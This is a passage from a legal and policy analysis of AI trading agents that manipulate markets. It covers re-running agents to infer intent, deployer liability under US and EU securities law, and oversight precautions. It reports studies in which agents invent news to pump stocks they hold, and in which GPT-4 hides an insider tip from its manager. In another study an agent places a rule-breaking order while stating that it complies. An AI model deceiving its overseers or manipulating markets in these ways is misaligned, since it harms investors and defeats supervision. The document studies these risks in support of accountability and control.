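A re-run can also test whether an agent would have bought shares if it couldn't promote them. Suppose an agent bought 600,000 shares and then promoted them. An investigator could restore it to the moment before the first purchase, give it the same information, and run it 100 times with its posting tool and 100 times without. If it bought the shares in 80 of the runs with the tool and 10 of the runs without it, the purchase depended heavily on being able to promote them. That would be strong evidence of a scheme even though nobody had written one down. If it bought equally often either way, the purchase would look more like an ordinary investment that the agent later promoted.

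Byrd's experiment used a simulated market to compare an agent's profits with and without posting. This comparison is harder to make for a real scheme. Recorded prices can't show how other traders would have behaved without the posts, so the investigator has to simulate those traders. The agent's first purchase is the easiest decision to test, because nobody had yet reacted to its posts.

One re-run is not enough, because language-model agents can behave differently each time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs in which agents sorted suspicious transactions or dealt with faulty financial data. In one set-up, the agent reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. When one record contained a negative trade price, the agent quarantined it all three times but called the tool for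 alerting a human only once. A trading agent might likewise buy the same stock after checking a company filing in one run and a chat group in another, and those two purchases could mean different things.

Whether an agent appears consistent also depends on how many times an investigator runs it. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent chooses one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. An investigator should therefore report how often each decision occurred, not just whether the agent repeated it.

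Re-runs work best when one deployer controls the agent, has kept an exact copy of the model, and has stored its inputs where neither the agent nor its operators could alter them. Current research systems fall well short of these conditions. The studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded at most three of the five elements. Commercial firms may keep better records than academic researchers do, but the law on record-keeping was not designed for an agent's prompts and memory.

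Even careful researchers lose important details. In the runs Khatchadourian analysed, the software had rewritten the logs for cases in which the agent's decision changed, and had left the tools' results blank. A reviewer would most want to see the tools' results in those cases.

The version of the model available to an investigator may also differ from the one that made the trades. Many deployers rent a language model from a company that can update it without notice. A reinforcement learning agent that keeps training while it trades also changes, so only a saved copy from the right date can reproduce what it did. If a re-run gives a different result and the version is uncertain, investigators can't tell whether chance, an update or a missing input caused the difference.

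Re-running one agent may also reveal only part of a scheme. If the other agents belong to strangers, each owner has separate records, and some owners may be abroad or have deleted everything. Working out which agent was responsible is difficult even when all the agents belong to one team. Ren and colleagues cite a test outside finance in which the best method identified the agent responsible for a team's failure 53.5% of the time, and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

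An agent's own explanations can help predict its trades, but they may not give the real reasons for them. Ouyang and Sui found that traders whose notes leaned towards buying were more likely to buy. However, GPT-4 hid its use of an insider tip from its manager. In one of Luo and colleagues' simulations, the rules banned trades at prices more than 10% away from the previous day's close. The trading agent noted that the stock had risen 15.4%, tried to sell it anyway, and stated that the order complied with all the rules.

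An agent's explanation of its trades can also mislead a reviewer. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to audit orders from their simulated market, it accepted more invalid orders if it could see the trader's reasoning. It made this error less often when told to explicitly check each order. Human investigators may be misled in the same way, so they would benefit from comparing an agent's trades and posts with broker and platform records before reading the agent's explanation for them.

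## Who is responsible when no person decided to manipulate

A trading agent might buy a stock, post about a contract it had invented and sell to people who believed the post, all without anyone asking it to. US securities law cannot punish the program, because the Exchange Act applies to persons, meaning human beings, companies and governments. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law on acting for others, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A trading agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and a court has to ask what the person who used it intended, knew or should have checked.

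### Three deployers

Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark each connect a language-model agent to a brokerage account and a social media account. Each agent buys 600,000 shares of a small company at 50 cents, posts that the company has won a contract that doesn't exist, and sells the shares at an average of $2.

Suppose Adams told an automated agent to raise a stock's price and then sell, and the agent did so by spreading a lie. This is an ordinary pump-and-dump, and the instruction is excellent evidence of intent. Adams did not choose the lie, but a person who knowingly starts a fraudulent scheme does not have to choose each false statement to be liable for it. If Adams did this at work and for an employer's benefit, the employer is generally liable too. Under section 20(a) of the Exchange Act, so is anyone who controlled Adams, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the fraud. If the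 employer is a broker or an investment adviser, the SEC can also charge it with failing to supervise Adams.

Baker told the agent only to make money, but first ran 50 trials in a simulated market. In six of them, the agent invented news about a stock it held. Baker read the results and let the agent trade 100 stocks anyway. At that rate, Baker should have expected about 12 false promotions, and the chance of none was about three in a million. Going ahead after these results looks much more like recklessness than it would if the agent had misbehaved once in a crude test. Baker could then fairly reply that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to a real market.

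Recklessness is enough for Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a)(1) in most courts. It is not enough for section 9(a)(2), which requires a purpose of inducing others to trade, or for the criminal fraud statute. Prosecutors could still argue wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court defined in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. They would have a good argument if Baker stopped recording the agent's posts after seeing the trials. Baker's employer and supervisors could be liable in the same way as Adams's.

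Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who sue Baker must set out facts that give a strong inference of scienter before they can normally demand any documents. The facts they need are in Baker's test results, which the SEC, unlike the investors, can subpoena at the start.

Clark tested the agent carefully, saw nothing wrong and had no warning from anyone else. Clark had no intent to deceive and was not reckless. Whether Clark was negligent depends on what a reasonable deployer would have done, and careful testing is a good defense. If Clark had skipped the tests, the SEC could argue under section 17(a)(2) that Clark carelessly obtained money by means of an untrue statement.

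Employer liability, control-person liability and the failure-to-supervise charge do not apply here, because each makes someone answer for another person's violation, and Clark or Clark's employer would be answering for software. Some courts allow investors to show that a company acted with scienter without naming the guilty employee. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), the federal appeals court in Chicago imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. The court reasoned that such an announcement would imply scienter because the executives who approved it would have known enough to recognize it as false. That inference fails if nobody approved the agent's post.

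Clark's position can change within a day. If Clark reads the post on Tuesday, realises the contract is imaginary and lets the agent keep selling on Wednesday, the later sales are made knowingly.

### Who "makes" a statement that an agent writes

Under *Janus*, the maker of a statement is the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over its content and whether to communicate it. The Supreme Court compared this to a speech, which a speechwriter may draft but whose content the speaker controls. If a deployer reads and approves each post drafted by a language model, the deployer is the maker and the model is in the speechwriter's position.

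When the agent publishes directly, no person acts as the speaker, but the deployer probably still makes the statement. The post appears under the deployer's account, and the Court in *Janus* treated attribution as strong evidence of who the maker is. The deployer could also have limited what the agent posted, or withdrawn its access. A deployer could respond that authority over content means a real opportunity to decide what a statement says, and that Clark learned of this one only afterwards. A judge who accepted that argument would have to conclude that nobody made the statement. *Janus* gives little support for that result, because the Court was deciding which of two companies was the maker. The developer of the language model is much less likely to be the maker, since it doesn't decide what a customer's account publishes.

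*Lorenzo* applies only when someone knew of the deception, so it covers Adams, and it would cover Baker if Baker saw the false post and shared it. It does not strengthen the case against Clark. Even if Clark is the maker of the statement, Rule 10b-5 requires scienter.

The SEC can often avoid the question by suing under section 17(a)(2), which doesn't contain the word "make". In *SEC v. Big Apple Consulting* (2015), the federal appeals court in Atlanta declined to apply the *Janus* test to that section. The question matters more to private investors, who generally can't sue under section 17(a). The Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994) that they also can't sue people who merely aid someone else's violation of section 10(b).

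### Where earlier algorithm cases found intent

In 2014 the SEC settled with Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm. For about six months in 2009, Athena's program had traded heavily in the last two seconds of almost every trading day to push the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq stocks. The program traded too fast for anyone to approve its orders, but people had designed it to move closing prices and discussed the strategy by email. They called it "Gravy," and one manager urged colleagues to do it "with enough size." Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

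At Michael Coscia's trial, the programmer who built his software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work like a decoy. The code supported this. It cancelled a large order after a fraction of a second, as soon as the order began to fill, or once Coscia's small order on the other side had gone through. Someone who wanted the large orders filled would have had no reason to cancel them when they began to fill.

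*United States v. Thakkar* (2019) tested how far responsibility extends to people who only build the tools. Jitesh Thakkar's company had written software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue, where they were least likely to fill. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge for lack of evidence that Thakkar had agreed to a crime. The jury couldn't agree on the remaining charges, with most jurors favouring acquittal, and prosecutors dropped the case. They had failed to prove Thakkar's intent although the function was custom-built, so this kind of charge would be even harder to prove against the developer of a general-purpose language model, unless there is evidence that the developer knew what a customer was doing.

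A learned strategy may leave none of this evidence. In Byrd's simulation, nobody wrote a rule for when the agent should post, so no programmer could testify about its purpose. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes Joe Hall, a partner at the firm, who wrote that June that manipulation doctrine was "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". Hall regards agentic AI as a direct threat to that design.

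People still choose the agent's reward, tools and tests, and decide whether to continue after seeing the results. Some of these choices would be evidence of intent. A deployer would struggle to give an innocent reason for rewarding an agent for the number of replies its posts about a stock attracted while it held that stock. Rewarding an agent for profit and giving it a social media account is much weaker evidence, because a firm could have ordinary reasons for both.

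### What remains when nobody had scienter

Several legal routes do not depend on a guilty state of mind.

| Route | Who can use it | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 17(a)(2) | SEC | Money obtained through a false statement, and carelessness | Fails if the deployer took reasonable care |
| Section 17(a)(3) | SEC | A practice that operates as a fraud on buyers, and carelessness | Uncertain if the agent only made genuine trades |
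| Investment Advisers Act, section 206(2) | SEC | An adviser's careless deception of clients | Covers only advisers |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 and FINRA Rule 3110 | SEC and FINRA | Inadequate controls or supervision at a broker | Does not reach a deployer who isn't in the brokerage business |
| State laws based on the Uniform Securities Act | Buyers | A false statement by a seller who can't prove reasonable care | The buyer usually has to have bought from that seller |

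Section 17(a)(3) is the closest US law comes to a test based on effects, since the Supreme Court in *Aaron* read it as focusing on a practice's effect on buyers. It might cover an agent that, like Mizuta's program, bought heavily to start a trend and sold to the investors who followed. But a court that thinks real purchases deceive nobody would probably reject the charge.

Investment advisers have less protection. *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) concerned an adviser that bought shares, recommended them to clients as long-term investments and sold after the price rose. The Supreme Court held that the SEC could stop the practice without proving intent to injure the clients. An adviser whose automated agent did the same would have difficulty defending itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

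Of the routes in the table, only the state-law one lets buyers sue, and it puts the burden of proof on the seller. It is hard to use in practice because a follower who buys on an exchange can rarely show whose shares they received.

The SEC's priorities may matter as much as its powers. According to Armstrong Teasdale's *Setting the Tone*, a law firm's review of chairman Paul Atkins's first year, the agency's enforcement staff have been concentrating on fraud and manipulation, "with a clear distinction between error and fraud". The SEC might treat Clark's case, and even a case of careless testing, as error.

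### Misleading signals in European law

Article 12(1)(a) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation by the effect of the trading and does not mention intent. It covers any trade, order or other behaviour that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about a security's supply, demand or price, or that fixes the price at an abnormal or artificial level. A trader can avoid liability by showing that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that regulators have formally accepted.

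The rule for false statements is closer to US law. Article 12(1)(c) applies if the person who spread the information "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading. Under this standard, a careless deployer would be liable, but Clark probably would not. The regulation therefore differs most from US law when an agent moves a price only by trading.

Article 12(2)(d) describes a pump-and-dump almost exactly. It prohibits taking a position in a security, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the opinion was false. The EU's separate crypto regulation has similar prohibitions, so an EU buyer of a token may have protection that a US buyer of a meme coin lacks.

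In practice the difference is smaller than it appears from the wording. An EU directive requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional manipulation, and national law can add a fault requirement to administrative fines. Under German law, for example, a person can be fined for manipulation only if they acted intentionally or with gross carelessness.

The EU also regulates how firms build and run trading systems. Its main securities directive, MiFID II, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that stop anyone from using their systems for market abuse. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, told firms that management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

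### What US brokers must already do

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires a broker that sends orders to an exchange, or gives customers access to one, to manage the risks of doing so. The broker must block orders that exceed set credit limits or look like mistakes. It must also have procedures for complying with trading rules, which the SEC has said include monitoring for manipulation after trades. The broker must keep control of these safeguards itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

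The SEC can charge a brokerage under Rule 15c3-5 without proving that anyone meant harm. In August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC charged it under the rule in 2013, and Knight paid $12 million. Because nobody at Knight wanted those trades, the case is a useful precedent for an agent that goes wrong inside a brokerage.

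FINRA Rule 3110 requires brokers to supervise their staff and business through a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. For supervising trading algorithms, FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09 (2015) recommends assessing a strategy's risks before launch, testing the code, monitoring the results and being able to switch the system off quickly. The notice creates no new rule, but it would help a court decide what a reasonable firm does. Since 2017 FINRA has also required the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which at least helps investigators identify them.

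These duties fit less well when the agent belongs to a customer. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that Public began rolling out agents on March 31, 2026, and that Robinhood launched agentic trading in shares on May 27. According to a letter from Foster and Sherman (2026) to the SEC's chairman, the brokers disclose that they do not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' agents.

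A disclaimer of this kind can't cancel a regulatory duty. The broker must still monitor customers' trading for manipulation and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, whether a person or a program placed the order. But a customer's agent doesn't count as a member of the broker's staff under Rule 3110. Rule 15c3-5 applies to whichever broker gives the order access to the exchange. Because retail brokers often pass orders to wholesale dealers, that broker may be a firm that doesn't know an agent was involved.

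The larger problem is that, if Clark is a private individual, no firm has a duty to supervise both the trades and the posts. A retail broker sees the trades, and a social media platform sees the posts.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has proposed no special rules for trading agents. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. In August 2025 it created a task force that, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026), is developing AI tools for the agency's own work. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (May 2026), Atkins called it a mistake to treat AI as needing an entirely new set of rules and said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". Read literally, that would make Clark's firm responsible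 too, but these were the chairman's personal remarks, and the statutes still require some fault.

Foster and Sherman, the senior Democrats on two House financial subcommittees, and five colleagues sent their letter on June 23, 2026. They asked 13 questions, including what liability AI developers bear, whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, whether agents trained alike could contribute to manipulation, and whether Congress needs to legislate. They wanted answers by July 31. On August 13, elmerdata.ai found no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

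FINRA has been more specific about the technology. Its December 2025 oversight report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, wrote that an agent with a poorly designed reward function could learn to make decisions that harm investors or markets. Ruppert also noted that agents may exceed their authority and that their reasoning can be hard to audit. The article created no new requirements. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reported that FINRA asked brokers in December 2026 to tighten their controls on AI.

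The Bank of England came closest to describing learned manipulation. In April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and then act to make them more likely. Wang and Saxena note that in mid-2026 the Bank also warned that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. Both warnings concerned the stability of the financial system, which a pump-and-dump in one microcap would hardly affect.

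### Proposals to change the standard

Hall wants Congress to act soon. In another article in the same series, which Davis Polk summarises, Hall argued against repeating the "trial-and-error enforcement approach" that regulators took to crypto. The law professor Tom Lin takes nearly the opposite view. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* reports that Lin favours "regulation by enforcement", with higher penalties for financial firms whose AI is involved in misconduct and leniency for firms that tried to prevent it. Lin would score a firm's culpability, much as the federal sentencing guidelines do for companies.

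Critics of Lin's approach object that similar violations could bring very different penalties and that firms wouldn't know in advance what the rules required. Lin accepts that regulators should publish clear guidance. A more serious problem is that the higher penalties apply only after someone has proved a violation. Lin's proposal would give Baker a strong reason to take the trial results seriously, but it wouldn't create a case against Clark.

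Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argued that opaque trading programs can undermine legal tests built on intent and causation. One response is to judge trading by its effects, but honest orders have large effects in small stocks, as Harry Moore's order for 1,000 shares showed. A test based on effects could also catch traders like those in Ouyang and Sui's simulation, who produced a bubble without any scheme.

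Strict liability would make deployers pay for harm even if they had been careful. Supporters can point out that the deployer chose to use the agent, keeps its profits and is better placed than a stranger to prevent or insure against the damage. But a careful deployer would pay as much as a careless one, and some deployers would respond by withdrawing useful agents, including those that supply liquidity in thinly traded stocks.

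Section 7 of the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023) proposed a compromise. Anyone who deployed an AI model would be "deemed to satisfy the scienter, other state of mind, or negligence requirements" of securities law for everything the model did, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Clark would have avoided this presumption by producing the test results. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) called the clause "bad economics and bad law" because it could put blame on companies that only supplied the AI. The clause covered people who deploy a model or cause someone to deploy it, so it is debatable how far it reached suppliers.

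The clause had a more serious problem under section 9(a)(2), where purpose is the only element that separates manipulation from ordinary buying, since any large purchase in a thin market can move the price. If purpose is assumed, an agent that makes several honest purchases of a microcap has violated section 9(a)(2) unless its deployer can prove reasonable precautions. The clause was also not limited to civil cases.

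The bill lapsed with that Congress. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) in August. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *FAIRR Act*, it would require the SEC to write rules within 180 days on testing, monitoring, human oversight and limits on AI use by brokers, dealers and companies that issue securities. The summary doesn't mention deemed scienter. This bill, too, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

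A duty to test would have a large advantage over the present law, which can discourage testing by making liability depend on what a deployer knew. Baker is at legal risk because of the trials, and a deployer who never ran any might look more like Clark. Negligence liability under section 17(a) reduces this incentive not to test, but only the government can enforce that section, and it has to persuade a court that a reasonable person would have tested. An explicit duty would remove the need to prove that. Its cost would fall hardest on small deployers, and a private investor who rents an agent has no realistic way to build a simulated market. For retail agents, it would make more sense to place the duty on the company that sells or connects them.

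The main argument for leaving the law unchanged is that it already covers much of this conduct. Adams is clearly liable, Baker probably is, and brokers must control the orders they handle. Researchers have demonstrated learned manipulation only in simulations, so new rules might burden thousands of harmless trading programs to prevent something nobody has yet found in a real market. That is a good reason not to presume guilt from trading patterns, since many of the alerts that remain after an analyst's checks may still concern innocent traders.

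It is a weaker reason for letting Clark keep the money. Clark's agent gained $900,000 from a false statement, and its followers lost the same amount. A narrow rule could require a deployer to return profits that an agent made by selling a security after posting something materially false about it, without imposing a fine or requiring a finding of fraud. Section 16(b) of the Exchange Act is a precedent. It requires company insiders to hand over profits from buying and selling their company's shares within six months, whatever their intentions. The proposed rule would not affect honest trading, because it would apply only after a false statement, and a court can check whether a statement was false. It would not help victims when one firm's agent posts the statement and an unrelated firm's agent sells.

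### Practical precautions

The simplest precaution is to prevent any one agent from both posting and trading. Running two programs isn't enough if the trading agent still controls the tone of the posts, as it did in Byrd's experiment. The separation is effective only if the trading program can't influence the posts and the posting program can't see the firm's holdings or be rewarded for the firm's trading profits.

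If one agent must both trade stocks and post about them, its deployer can block it from posting about any stock it holds or has recently traded. A weaker alternative is to attach the agent's current holding and any pending sell orders to each post. This disclosure would reveal when an agent that claims to be "holding" is selling, but it wouldn't excuse a false statement about a contract. Some readers will also buy despite the disclosure, as some recipients did in Frieder and Zittrain's study of stock spam.

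Before launch, deployers can also compare the agent's behaviour with and without its posting tool. Ideally, they would add a control that Byrd's experiment lacked, in which the tone of the posts is random. It is a warning sign if the agent buys more of a thinly traded stock when it can post, or sells soon after posting.

A few test runs without misbehavior are weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 independent runs will show no misbehavior. The same agent, run once on each of 100 stocks, would have a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once. Checks therefore have to continue after launch, for example by holding back any factual claim about a company until software or a person has matched it to a filing.

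Limits on position size reduce the damage when a check fails. In the linear model of price impact, halving an agent's maximum holding halves the most it can make from a given crowd of followers. The limit has to be outside the language model, where the agent can't reason its way around it. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found that none described an emergency stop that worked without waiting for the language model. None of the seven with public code enforced a position limit outside the model. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

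InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes strong logging as an emerging baseline expectation for brokers. A deployer's lawyer might worry that complete logs will help the other side, as they would in Baker's case. But Clark needs records of the tests to prove the defence that they were careful and showed nothing.
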